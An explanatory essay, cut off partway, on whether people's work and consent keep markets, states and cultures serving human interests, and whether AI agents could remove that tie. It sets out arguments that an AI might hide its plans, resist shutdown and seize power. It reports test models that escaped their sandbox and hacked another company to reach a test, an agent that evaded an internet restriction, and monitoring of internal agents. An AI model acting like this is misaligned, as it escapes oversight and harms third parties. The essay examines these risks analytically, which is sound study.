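# Are markets, states and cultures kept tied to human interests because people run them, and would AI agents break the tie?

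## The objection that nobody controls the future, and the reply that people run everything

Some philosophers and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers think that advanced AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or some other event that permanently destroys most of what humanity could have become. In one common version of the worry, humanity, even if it survives, loses control of its future to AI agents, software that pursues a goal over many steps and acts in the world without a person choosing each step.

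The worry depends on humanity having some control to lose, and some people who otherwise take AI risk seriously have doubted that it does. Nobody planned the spread of farming or the industrial revolution. Markets, states and cultures are societal systems, meaning large arrangements whose overall results nobody chooses, and most of what happens to people happens inside them.

One answer, the dependence reply, is compatible with nearly all of the objection. Perhaps nobody steers societal systems, but they cannot run without people's work, consent and survival, so their results stay tied to human interests. If the reply is right, this dependence is a reason the unsteered world has been as tolerable as it has, and AI agents could remove it by doing the work, making the purchases and enforcing the rules themselves. The reply is largely a claim about history and economics, so evidence from either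 could count against it.

### The argument that humanity could lose control

The philosopher Toby Ord (2020), in *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control*, an extract from his book *The Precipice*, gives a compact version of the argument. He starts from the claim that "Humanity is currently in control of its own fate". The rest goes roughly like this:

1. People can choose their future and chimpanzees cannot, and the difference comes from human mental abilities.
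2. Researchers may build an AI system that surpasses those abilities in almost every domain.
3. Nobody knows how to write human values into such a system, or how to have it infer them fully from behaviour, so it will at best pursue a flawed copy of them.
4. Resources help with almost any goal, and being switched off or rewritten gets in the way of it. A capable agent therefore has reason to gather resources and to keep itself running.
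5. People would interfere if they noticed, so the agent also has reason to hide what it is doing until they can no longer resist.
6. If the agent is far more intelligent than people, it will probably win the conflict, and control of the future goes with it.

Ord does not think the agent would need robots. Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan took control of large parts of the world by using words to get other people to fight for them, and an AI system could pay, persuade or blackmail people in the same way. (An agent that works like this still depends on people, at least at first.)

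Joe Carlsmith, also a philosopher, divided a similar argument into six premises in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). The last three are that some misaligned systems, whose goals differ from what people intended, will seek power over humans in high-impact ways; that the problem will grow until humanity as a whole has lost its power; and that this would be an existential catastrophe. In April 2021 he put a rough probability on each premise and arrived at about 5% for such a catastrophe by 2070. By May 2022 his estimate was above 10%.

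Ord's opening claim can mean two things. The weaker claim is that people have more power than chimpanzees, which is plainly true, because what happens to chimpanzees depends far more on human decisions than the other way round. The much stronger claim is that humanity as a whole chooses its future. The weaker claim is enough to show that AI systems could become more powerful than people. To show that people would thereby lose control of the future, and not just that one group without control of it would replace another, Ord seems to need something closer to the stronger claim.

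### The objection that humanity has no such control now

The researcher Ben Garfinkel disputed the bold claim on the Effective Altruism Forum. He wrote that no one in the past ten thousand years decided that farming would displace hunting and gathering, that states would grow more complex, that slavery would become common or that social hierarchies would harden. As long as there is strong competition or a lot of random drift, he argued, "no generation ever really gets to choose the future".

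Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, a longer treatment that Garfinkel supervised, explains how farming spread. Land feeds more farmers than foragers, so farming societies grew larger and tended to win fights with foragers over territory. Over thousands of years, foragers moved away, died or took up farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than the foragers they displaced, which is why the writer Jared Diamond called agriculture the worst mistake in human history. Assadi replies that it wasn't a mistake, because nobody chose it. He treats this account as plausible but not settled.

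Assadi calls a future like this evolutionary: competition between actors takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. He thinks three things could prevent it: a world government, very strong coordination among many powers, or a military advantage for defenders so large that each community could ignore its rivals. He also admits that competition seems to drive the modern world less than it drove the ancient one. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, apparently at some cost to their economies, and some constitutions have lasted for centuries though they aren't obviously the most competitive arrangement. But he suspects that this weaker pressure may be temporary, since it depends on wealth far above subsistence and on technology that changes too fast for competition to eliminate the losers.

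*On the emergence of history's reins*, an essay on the same forum, argues that people have control at small and medium scales. They can plan a building or a mass vaccination campaign. They rarely try to decide what international politics should look like in fifty years, and they often fail when they do, because they understand long-run effects poorly, care more about the short run and find it hard to act together. For example, many people like to eat meat, and markets have turned that preference into factory farming, which many people find repugnant.

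Not everyone accepts the picture. The AI researcher Paul Christiano wrote in *What failure looks like* (2019) that people who think and talk about the future they want are a powerful force, able to steer humanity's course, and that this force will weaken as other kinds of reasoning outgrow it. Some history is on his side. People did campaign against slavery, and they did set out to eradicate smallpox and succeed. Even the authors of the essay on history's reins say that the barriers to steering are barriers of degree. So I think the objection holds in a modest form: people have had some influence on the long run, but they have never had the sort of control that Ord's opening sentence suggests. (The AI researcher Katja Grace has pressed a related objection that uses corporations.)

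Garfinkel still saw reasons to worry. He thought the phrase "losing control of our future" combined several worries, and he offered three he found clearer. Even the most powerful individuals might have unusually little influence over their own lives. Future people might be unusually dissatisfied with the world they live in. Or humanity might miss a rare chance to take control by coordinating well and then locking certain things in. His example was *The Matrix*, in which machines keep people in a simulated world. Its characters may have about as much control over the long run as hunter-gatherers did, but they have far less control over their own lives. He added that all three could happen even if AI systems behaved roughly as their users intended.

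One reply in the thread defends the original phrase. Its author seems to be someone named Pablo, whom a later participant credits with a suggestion of this kind. On this view, misaligned AI might deprive humanity of the potential to control its future, even if humanity has never exercised that potential. The later participant goes further, arguing that AI will take control one way or another, so shaping the transition is humanity's first and last opportunity. The reply is coherent, but it makes the loss rather speculative, because it concerns control that nobody has ever had and might never have got. Assadi thinks AI is one of the few technologies that might make real choice possible, because AI systems need not age or die and could hold a set of goals fixed for a very long time. If so, part of the potential that misaligned AI threatens exists only because of AI, which is awkward for the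 reply.

Another participant asked whether AI was opening up possibilities that people alive today would endorse much less than whatever future humans would otherwise decide. Garfinkel agreed, and added that the same had been true of farming from the point of view of hunter-gatherers. He also distinguished whether AI will make the outcome worse from whether people will have less freedom to choose it. He thought it possible that AI could turn out much worse by the values of people today than farming did by those of hunter-gatherers, even if neither group had a choice.

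The dependence reply concerns Garfinkel's first question, which is about outcomes. Its proponents can accept that no generation chooses the future and still argue that the futures nobody chose have so far stayed within bounds, for reasons that might not apply in a world of AI agents.

### Five ties between people and the systems they run

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest statement of the reply. The title refers to people losing influence over societal systems as AI replaces them in those systems, without any sudden seizure of power. The paper covers the economy, culture and the state in turn, and discusses at least five different ties between these systems and people. It helps to distinguish them because one can break while the others hold.

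Markets, states and cultures need human work. If a bus company pays too little, its drivers leave and the buses stay in the depot. This can push wages up even if nobody at the company cares about the drivers. Kulveit and colleagues note that the share of US national income paid for labour has stayed at around 60% for more than a century.

Firms also need human buyers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP. A café that serves bad coffee at a high price loses its customers to the one across the road. But most people have money to spend because somebody pays them to work, so machines that took over the work could also take away the customers, unless people got an income some other way.

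A state needs its people to consent, or at least to obey. Most drivers stop at a red light at night when no police are around, and most taxpayers file a return without a visit from an inspector. A state that had to force each of these acts would need more enforcers than it could employ. Kulveit and colleagues add that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security forces. But a driver may stop because they think the traffic rules are fair or because they fear a fine, so compliance is weak evidence that a rule serves the people who follow it.

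A practice needs living people to carry it on. A family recipe lasts as long as somebody cooks it, and people would soon stop cooking one that regularly made the family ill. Kulveit and colleagues argue that, in a similar way, customs that badly damaged the people who held them tended to disappear when those communities lost out to others, which limited the harm a custom could do. The limit is loose, since customs also drift, and some harmful ones last a long time.

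The last tie is the human nature that all decision-makers share. A housing officer who has to evict a family in January knows what it is to be cold, and may find a reason to wait until March. Kulveit and colleagues describe how officials filter the letter of the law through their own judgement in this way. Garfinkel makes a more general version of the point in his thread, in reply to the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson sees no reason to single out AI when people worry about changing values, since human culture is already flexible enough to produce almost any values. Garfinkel answers that human biology creates at least very strong biases towards certain values, and that an AI system need not share them.

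This tie differs from the others because it doesn't give people leverage, meaning the ability to withhold something another party needs or to make things worse for it. People can withhold work, money, obedience and, in a sense, the next generation of cooks, but not their human nature. Human nature can protect people who have no leverage at all, like the family facing eviction, but only if the person with the power happens to feel for them.

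### Explicit steering and implicit alignment

People sometimes steer a societal system explicitly, by voting, regulating, striking, boycotting a company or choosing a job because they believe in the industry. Implicit alignment is the degree to which a system serves people because it cannot run without them, whether or not anyone intends it. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of a cup of coffee. A person in a rich country can reliably buy one thanks to farmers, agricultural scientists, logistics workers and baristas, most of whom are looking after their own interests. Kulveit and colleagues argue that most of what drives the economy works this way, and that implicit alignment may matter more than the visible mechanisms of elections and laws.

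Explicit steering depends partly on people being needed. A strike works only because the employer needs the strikers, and a boycott works only if the company needs those customers. A vote is a partial exception, since a citizen has a legal right to it whatever their labour is worth. However, Kulveit and colleagues expect that elections could still be held but matter less once a government no longer needs its citizens for much.

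The distinction is central to their argument, which has six claims. Societal systems now broadly produce what people want, though nothing guarantees this. Explicit human action and the systems' reliance on human labour and thought keep them that way. If AI reduces that reliance, it weakens both. Societal systems also already reward some outcomes that are bad for people, and AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do. The societal systems act on one another, so problems in one spread to others, as when a company uses its money to change the law and then makes more money under the new law. Finally, if several systems go wrong together, people could lose the ability to command resources or influence events, and eventually perhaps to feed themselves.

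In the argument made by Kulveit and colleagues, every AI system could do what its owner asks, and firms and governments that keep people in the loop would still lose out to those that don't. Ord's argument, by contrast, depends on an agent that hides its plans and fights for power. The argument by Kulveit and colleagues also doesn't depend on anybody having been in control to begin with, so "nobody controls the future" is a weaker objection to it than to Ord's. Garfinkel made a similar point in the thread when he remarked that the available technology influences which sorts of societies emerge and last. If that is right, technology that can replace people should change which societies do so, and there is no particular reason to expect the change to favour people.

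Evidence is hard to find. Kulveit and colleagues say that people have trouble recognising how much implicit alignment matters "because we have never seen its absence". This seems right to me as an explanation of why people overlook it, but it is also a problem for their own case. If nobody has seen a large society that could do without people, then nobody has seen how badly one would treat them, and other things might be protecting them. Laws, habits, savings and the ownership of capital could all outlast the need for human labour, at least for a while. History does offer partial absences, in times and places where a system needed some things from people and could do without others.

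A footnote in the paper limits what the reply can establish. Kulveit and colleagues define alignment as the degree to which a system satisfies what people want, individually or collectively. They do not claim that present systems satisfy human preferences completely, and they leave aside whether the systems are ethical or just. What people want can differ from what is in their interests. The paper's abstract refers to "human interests", while the version published at a machine-learning conference, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), has "human preferences" in the same place. The difference matters when satisfying one person's preference makes another person miserable. Human trafficking, which they mention, is driven by human demand and depends on people at every point, as buyers, traffickers and victims.

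So even if the dependence reply is true, it doesn't show that markets, states and cultures have been good to people. At most it shows that they could not treat too many of the people they relied on too badly for too long. Kulveit and colleagues give roughly this account of history. States seized property, revoked rights and carried out genocide, but the systems involved still relied on people, so people kept some influence, and a system that failed to support basic human needs would eventually collapse. People could suffer a great deal before that happened. The account also leaves open whose needs count, since a shortage of bus drivers, for example, helps bus drivers but not someone who can't work.

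Any case where a system depended on people, or stopped depending on them, therefore raises two questions. The first is whether the need for people protected people's interests, as it must have for the reply to hold, and if so, whose. The second is what changes when something other than a person can meet that need. The answer depends partly on which tie has broken. A bus company that replaces its drivers with machines might still need passengers, and a government that no longer needs its citizens' taxes might still need some of them to serve as police.

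## Companies staffed by people, and companies staffed by AI agents

Companies are a good place to look for the restraining effect of people, because they have goals, some are very powerful, and until recently people did nearly all of their work. To test the argument for an existential catastrophe from AI, Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, replaced "AI system" with "corporation" and looked at whether the conclusion still seemed to follow.

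### The argument with "corporation" in it

After the change, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Any given corporation is likely to be goal-directed, since behaviour that pushes consistently towards some outcome is economically valuable.
2. A superhumanly capable corporation would probably want outcomes about as bad for people as an empty universe. Most goals give their holder a reason to want control of everything, and a goal such as "maximize company revenue" can be useful for a while and very harmful later. Even if people found a safe goal, they wouldn't know how to give it to the corporation reliably.
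3. Corporations like this could take the future out of human hands, either quickly, through powerful new technology, or slowly, by building up money and influence.

A couple of pieces don't carry over, but Grace doesn't think the argument needs them. The revenue goal carries over unchanged, because she had already used it in the AI version as something a company might ask an AI system to pursue.

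Corporations already fit much of the description. They do things no individual could do, they seek power, and their goals often differ from those of the people around them. Grace agrees that the argument identifies real problems with corporations. But few people think corporations are about to end the world, so either most people are badly wrong about corporations or the argument lacks a premise.

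Grace suggests three premises that might fill the gap. Corporations may be safer than AI systems because they are "made of humans so can be somewhat reined in", because they aren't smart enough, or because they aren't coherent enough, meaning that their decisions don't all serve one consistent set of preferences. She doesn't choose between them, but she says anyone who relies on one should add it to the original argument, so that the argument applies to AI systems and not to corporations.

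The demand is fair, but she doesn't note that if corporations are safe because they are made of humans, then the argument applies better to a corporation the fewer humans it has. Replacing staff with AI agents would probably weaken the other two premises as well. The agents might make the company smarter, and ten thousand copies of one model might work against each other less often than ten thousand employees do. So the record of corporations, which comes from companies with human staff, is rather weak evidence about companies without them.

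### Governments, and the size of a company

One answer to Grace is that if the largest risks come from the most powerful AI systems, those systems should be compared with the most powerful human organisations. These are governments such as those of the United States and China, which are far more powerful than any company. Governments have a worse record than corporations. They have built nuclear arsenals and come close to using them, and some have killed millions of the people they ruled. They also stop companies from owning nuclear weapons, which a few might otherwise have acquired. Corporations may have done less harm partly because governments restrained them.

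On the other hand, no government has ever ruled everybody, and none has lasted forever. It isn't clear whether this supports the argument for AI catastrophe or undermines it. People staffed every one of these governments, which weakens the dependence reply because it suggests that human staff will go along with a lot of harm. Human staff may still keep the harm short of extinction, but that depends in large part on whether soldiers will refuse an order.

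Another answer is that companies are small relative to humanity, which has little to do with what their employees want. Grace argues in the same post that people are powerful mainly because they share knowledge and coordinate, and much less because each of them is clever. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years. Even a company that large is a tiny part of humanity and buys most of what it uses from the rest. A population of AI agents could grow as fast as somebody could build the chips, so it might not stay small as companies have. If size explains most of companies' good record, one company could replace all its staff with AI agents without much danger to the world, and the danger would become serious only when such companies made up a large part of the economy.

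Grace also gives a reason to expect companies to be slow to replace people with AI systems. She calls these systems "intrinsically untrustworthy" as employees, because nobody understands their values well enough to predict what they will do. Where trust matters, a company may prefer people even if they cost more.

### What staff do to a company's aims

An accountant whose manager asks her to backdate an invoice can refuse. If she is afraid to refuse, she can do it slowly and badly, or send a copy to a journalist. She can resign, or she and her colleagues can go on strike. She may also care about things other than profit, and spend an afternoon helping a small supplier in trouble.

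Sometimes this changes what a large company does. In 2018 Google had a contract to help the US Department of Defense analyse drone footage with AI. Several thousand employees signed a letter against it, about a dozen resigned, and Google decided not to renew the contract. Google could probably have found other engineers willing to do the work, but it was competing hard to keep the ones it had.

However, employees who refuse, leak or resign can lose their salary and perhaps their career, and these tactics work best for people who are hard to replace or who know a secret. Staff also use their leverage mostly for themselves. A strike over pay at a cigarette factory does nothing for smokers. Customers and neighbours benefit only when the workers happen to care about them.

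The tobacco industry is a hard case for the idea that companies stay tied to human interests because people run them. In December 1953, after studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, the heads of the big American cigarette companies met in New York and agreed on a joint response. For the next four decades they paid for advertising, publicity and research that made the danger look uncertain. A 1969 memo from the company Brown & Williamson contains the line "Doubt is our product". Executives, chemists, lawyers and publicists did this work, although smoking was as dangerous to them as to their customers.

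A few of the staff did resist. At Philip Morris in the early 1980s, the psychologist Victor DeNoble found that rats would press a lever to get nicotine, which suggested that it was addictive. The company stopped him from publishing and closed his laboratory in 1984, and he told Congress about it ten years later. Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a law firm that worked for Brown & Williamson, secretly copied thousands of pages of the tobacco company's documents, which reached the press in 1994. Jeffrey Wigand, Brown & Williamson's former head of research, spoke out on television in 1996. Their evidence helped US states win a settlement of more than $200 billion in 1998, and in 2006 a federal judge ruled that the companies had deceived the public for half a century.

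Tobacco company staff did make a difference, but about forty years late. The companies paid well, enforced confidentiality agreements and divided the work so that few people saw all of it. Smokers also fell ill decades after their first cigarette, far from the companies' offices. Outsiders did more than insiders. Independent researchers established the link with cancer, and smoking in the United States had been falling since the mid-1960s, well before the leaks.

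In this case human staff were much better at making a harm discoverable than at preventing it. It is hard to know whether AI agents would be worse. Their logs may record every step, unlike an office worker's memory. But the company keeps those logs, and an agent doesn't take copies of documents home as an employee might.

### A battery firm that loses its people

In his Slate Star Codex post *Ascended Economy?*, Scott Alexander imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars and loses its people one at a time. The inventor believes that technology improves the human race, the workers want to support their families, the chief executive wants a very big yacht, and the shareholders are saving for retirement. A mother buys one of the cars to take her child to soccer practice. The company exists to make a profit, but the people involved bring many other goals to it.

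Then the company replaces the inventor with an algorithm that optimises battery design, the workers with robots, and the chief executive with a superintelligent program that runs businesses. Each replacement raises profits, so a company that serves its shareholders has a reason to make all of them. Eventually an investment fund run by an algorithm owns the shares, and the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials. Alexander writes that if this happened everywhere, the economy would be "vast, incredibly efficient, and utterly pointless", even though it could keep opening mines and building factories.

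Each step removes a person's goals and their ability to say no. The inventor might have refused to sell a battery that sometimes caught fire, and the chief executive might have worried about prison. Alexander lists environmental destruction, slave labour, the capture of regulators and biased science among the things companies run by people already do. But he expects a company without people to be worse, because its only scruples would be those that somebody had managed to program in. Regulating it would mean solving the problem of giving an AI system good goals.

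He adds that it might be impossible to shut down. He imagines a ride-hailing program that takes payment in cryptocurrency and offers a small bounty to anyone who lends it computing power. A government could arrest the programmer, but to stop the program it would have to arrest every driver and passenger. This example is less worrying than it looks, because the program would earn nothing if the drivers and passengers stopped using it. A version with driverless cars that delivered goods between automated warehouses wouldn't depend on either.

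### A mine and a steelworks that trade only with each other

Companies can do without human customers if they sell only to each other. Alexander imagines one company that turns steel into mining robots, and another that uses mining robots to produce steel. Each will sell its product for money or for the other's product at a low enough price. They could fall into a stable loop and keep covering the universe with steel and robots, whether or not anyone wanted either.

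The loop could last only if a robot produces at least as much steel in its life as it takes to build one. Suppose that a robot takes 10 tonnes of steel to build and produces 30 tonnes before it wears out. If it sells for 20 tonnes, the robot maker and the steel company each gain 10 tonnes per robot. If both put everything back into production, the number of robots triples each generation, and one robot becomes about 59,000 after ten generations. If a robot produces only 8 tonnes in its life, the number of robots shrinks until none are left.

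The two companies in a productive loop would still need land with ore in it, electricity, computer chips and spare parts, and they would have to pay taxes in money. So they would have to sell some steel to outsiders, and people would again be their customers, directly or indirectly. To trade only with itself, the loop would have to include power stations, chip factories and whatever else it used, until it was something like a complete economy. Alexander doesn't know whether a loop like that could form, but he points out that one would be enough.

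Somebody would own the loop. Alexander argues that people had to invest in the first companies, so even if companies own other companies through many layers, the chain should end with people, whom he calls "stockholders of last resort". He then asks, "is this right?" If it is, somebody at the end of the chain is entitled to the surplus steel and has a reason to ask for it, since an owner who lets the loop reinvest everything for ever gets nothing out of it. The loop is therefore most likely to last if its owners aren't paying attention, with their shares in a fund that reinvests automatically.

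The chain of ownership from companies to people has a few gaps. Companies can own shares in each other, although some legal systems limit their right to vote those shares. A charitable foundation has no owner, and Alexander imagines a rich philanthropist setting up an automated one to support mathematical research. This doesn't trouble him, because if such an entity accounted for 0.1% of the preferences underlying the economy, people would still account for the other 99.9%.

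The comparison assumes that the shares stay constant. People spend some of what they earn, but an automated entity might spend nothing. If its wealth grew at 5% a year and everyone else's grew at 3%, its share of all wealth would take about 360 years to rise from 0.1% to half. Lawmakers would have time to notice, but a faster-growing economy would shorten that period.

Alexander also worries that if a hundred layers of companies separate a mine from any person, and each layer serves the next slightly imperfectly, the mine could end up doing something no person wants. If each layer kept, say, 99% of what the previous one passed on, about 37% would remain after a hundred layers.

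One of Alexander's readers, who signed as Graeme, replied that managers and investors are replaceable but billions of consumers are not, and that the change can go only as fast as people put AI systems in charge. This seems right about the early stages. But consumers need income, and ownership protects people only while courts enforce their claims. It also protects them roughly in proportion to what they own. The battery workers had leverage because the company needed them, and once robots replaced them, a worker without shares would have no leverage. Alexander didn't expect this future, because he thought a superintelligent system would come out of a laboratory before anyone could build an economy around it.

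### AI agents at the companies that make them

AI developers have gone some way down the same path as the battery firm. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published the most detailed figures. According to its *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Claude wrote more than 80% of the code being added to the company's codebase as of May, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

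These figures measure the typing of code more than the work as a whole. Engineers still direct Claude and review what it writes, and Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity and not quality. When it polled 130 of its research staff in March, the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with its newest model as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

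The company gave a group of Claude agents an open research problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best results the set-up allowed. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

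In September Anthropic added an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. It uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI isn't involved, to AL5, where AI works without any person. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it can do most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude was at AL4 for 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and that more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. None of the work Anthropic measured was at AL5.

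"Leads" is a generous description of Claude's role, because someone else sets the task and checks the result. The measurement also has weaknesses. Anthropic inferred the levels from internal messages and documents. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI systems to evaluate the work of AI systems is risky.

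Outside checks on automated AI research are rare. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, says that evidence on such research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. In November the nonprofit Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR) published a study based on about eleven weeks of access to Anthropic's data and interviews with its staff. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed AI itself was much of the reason.

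The estimate is uncertain, and the blogger thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives METR's range as about 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic also redacted parts of the report, including the analysis of what might slow the process down. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He also noted METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

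People at Anthropic still have leverage, but it now comes from choosing problems, judging results and reviewing code. The company needs people for that work, whereas it could lose much of its capacity to write code by hand without much trouble. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the bottleneck. A reviewer who refuses to approve a change is therefore in a strong position, at least until an automated reviewer replaces them. Anthropic already has a Claude reviewer that checks proposed changes for bugs.

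Informal favours between colleagues may be disappearing too. One Anthropic employee told the company that work used to depend on them, for example when someone needed help getting a script running. Asking Claude is faster, the employee said, but each time is "a lost bid for human collaboration". People who do each other favours also learn what the others are working on, and objections often start that way.

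AI agents can refuse too, because developers train models to turn down some requests. But then the employer has chosen what its worker will refuse, which is roughly the opposite of what happened at Google in 2018. Anthropic's safeguard is mostly monitoring. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August, and that an automated monitor checked every action and blocked about one in 47,000. Each week, a separate system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts for further automated review, and people saw about 50 of the most serious cases.

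### The July incident and the attempts to slow down

Monitoring matters because an agent can also do things that its employer doesn't want. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment, reached the open internet and hacked into another company's systems (Gold 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). The company was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms*, the models were trying to get at a cybersecurity test, and the episode lasted four days before they were shut off.

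Most human employees asked to do well on a test would probably not commit a crime against another company to get the answers, partly from conscience and partly from fear of prison. The incident shows that workers can bring goals other than profit into a company, and that those goals need not be human ones.

A week after the disclosure, more than a thousand employees of AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

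The signatories wanted to prepare mechanisms for later and didn't ask anyone to change pace yet, as the blogger thezvi explains in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Some coverage less accurately described the letter as a call to slow down. One copy of the letter has 1,171 signatures, and a later count gives 1,224.

The letter addressed the government, not the signatories' employers, and did not threaten to withhold work. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to Reuters' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*. Both companies welcomed the letter. For these reasons, it is not a clear case of staff reining in their companies, as at Google.

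The signatories blamed competition, writing that each company and each country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Shantanu Jain, a member of technical staff at OpenAI, was blunter in a comment that The Indian Express quoted. He said that by default it is in the interest of individual companies and countries to "push the accelerator all the way down", even if that is bad for humanity. If he is right, the companies are full of people with human concerns, including the people in charge, but their presence isn't enough to make the companies act on those concerns.

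Anthropic had already moved in this direction. It used to promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that promise in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. This is a reasonable position, since a careful company that stops may hand the lead to a careless one, but every company can make the same argument. In June Anthropic called for a verifiable global way to slow or pause development, and Fortune (2026) pointed out that it was doing so while preparing to sell shares to the public. The new shareholders would also be people, and most of them would want the share price to rise.

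Both companies nevertheless stopped some work. Axios reported in August, in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, that OpenAI had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. At the end of that month, Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. In September, after an agent in training got around a restriction on internet access, OpenAI announced a wider pause for its most capable models. According to the Associated Press, it said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

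People decided on these pauses, which probably hurt the companies in some way. But the reported reasons were security failures, which would also worry a company that cared only about profit, because customers don't want to buy a system that breaks into other companies. So the pauses are decent evidence that companies respond to incidents, but weak evidence that human staff make them act against their commercial interest.

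### Conflict and resistance in the gradual scenarios

The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, distinguishes positive feedback, which reinforces a trend, from negative feedback, which holds it back. He complains that gradual scenarios like that of Kulveit and colleagues contain only feedback that makes the risk worse, and that they show a society sliding towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition".

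His evidence is mostly historical. English textile workers known as Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, American screenwriters went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. He adds that the workers AI threatens are often skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than earlier groups.

He also coins the term "social singularity". A technological singularity is a supposed threshold at which AI begins to improve extremely fast. A social singularity would come earlier, when people's expectation of that threshold became strong enough to change the course of AI development. In that case, predicting disempowerment could help prevent it.

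The events of 2026 support part of this. A scenario in which nobody inside the AI companies objected and no company ever stopped a training run would already be wrong. The letter fits his account especially well because its signatories were reacting to something they expected, before it had happened.

But there is little sign so far that the resistance has changed the overall pace. The share of Anthropic's research that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% to 26% between February and August, probably mostly before the letter. METR's estimate of a doubled pace covers about a year, most of it also before the letter, so neither figure can show whether the letter slowed anything. McCandlish wrote, in the post that ETV Bharat reproduces, that METR thinks the pace could by default speed up further. The pauses delayed particular projects, and progress may have been faster still without them. Jedlička's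 definition of a social singularity requires a response strong enough to redirect development, and there was no clear sign of that by early November.

Jedlička's criticism of Kulveit and colleagues is also a little unfair. They do discuss explicit steering, and argue that it weakens as people become less necessary. Jedlička notes that they expect AI-enhanced security forces to hold back a revolution, but he doesn't really answer the point. The point matters because his examples rely on different kinds of leverage. The screenwriters could strike because the studios needed them to write scripts, and a studio with a good enough machine wouldn't. The Luddites' leverage didn't depend on being needed, since anyone can break a machine if nobody stops them. Their effect was often short-lived, as he admits, and in England the government sent soldiers against them.

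He still doesn't rule out a loss of control. He warns against assuming that societies will recover because they have recovered before, and accepts that a gradual decline could go on for a long time before unrest broke out. Failed unrest might even strengthen the existing order.

The disagreement is largely about timing. Strikes and resignations work best while a company still depends on the people who threaten them, so people who see what is coming and resist early have a much better chance than people who resist after their jobs have gone. At the AI companies, people still choose the research problems and approve the results. The signatories of the letter could have refused to do either until their employers agreed on a way to slow down, and they would have been very hard to replace in 2026, but they didn't try.

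## Caribbean sugar slavery: a system that needed workers but not their consent

Unlike the staff of an AI company, the enslaved people who grew sugar in the eighteenth-century British Caribbean could not resign, although the sugar business needed human labour at least as badly as any AI company does now. If a system's need for people were enough to protect them, the planters should have looked after these workers well.

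### How a sugar estate worked

English planters developed the system in Barbados between the 1640s and the 1660s. They borrowed money in London, built sugar mills and bought captives from Africa, and other colonies copied them. *Plantation Slavery in the British Caribbean* (Burnard 2023) describes large estates that grew the cane and made the sugar on the same land, each with between a few dozen and several hundred enslaved people. The enslaved workers dug the planting holes by hand, spread dung, weeded and cut the cane, and during the harvest many also worked a night shift boiling the juice.

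In 1754 Jamaica, the richest of these colonies, had about 120,000 enslaved people and at most 10,000 white people. The law treated the enslaved as property, and they made up about 40% of the colony's wealth. Owners had a great deal to lose when workers died, but deaths still exceeded births almost everywhere in the British Caribbean, and Burnard writes that without the slave trade the population would have dwindled to nothing. According to Sheridan's *The Slave Trade to Jamaica, 1702-1808* (1983), Jamaican planters needed some 575,000 new captives during the eighteenth century to increase the enslaved population by about 250,000.

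### Buying a worker or raising a child

Sheridan (1985), in *Doctors and Slaves*, thinks the main cause of this was probably the low price of captives. Planters generally believed it cost less to buy an adult from a slave ship than to raise a child to working age. They bought more men than women, which kept births down, and people who had just arrived from Africa died faster than people born on the islands.

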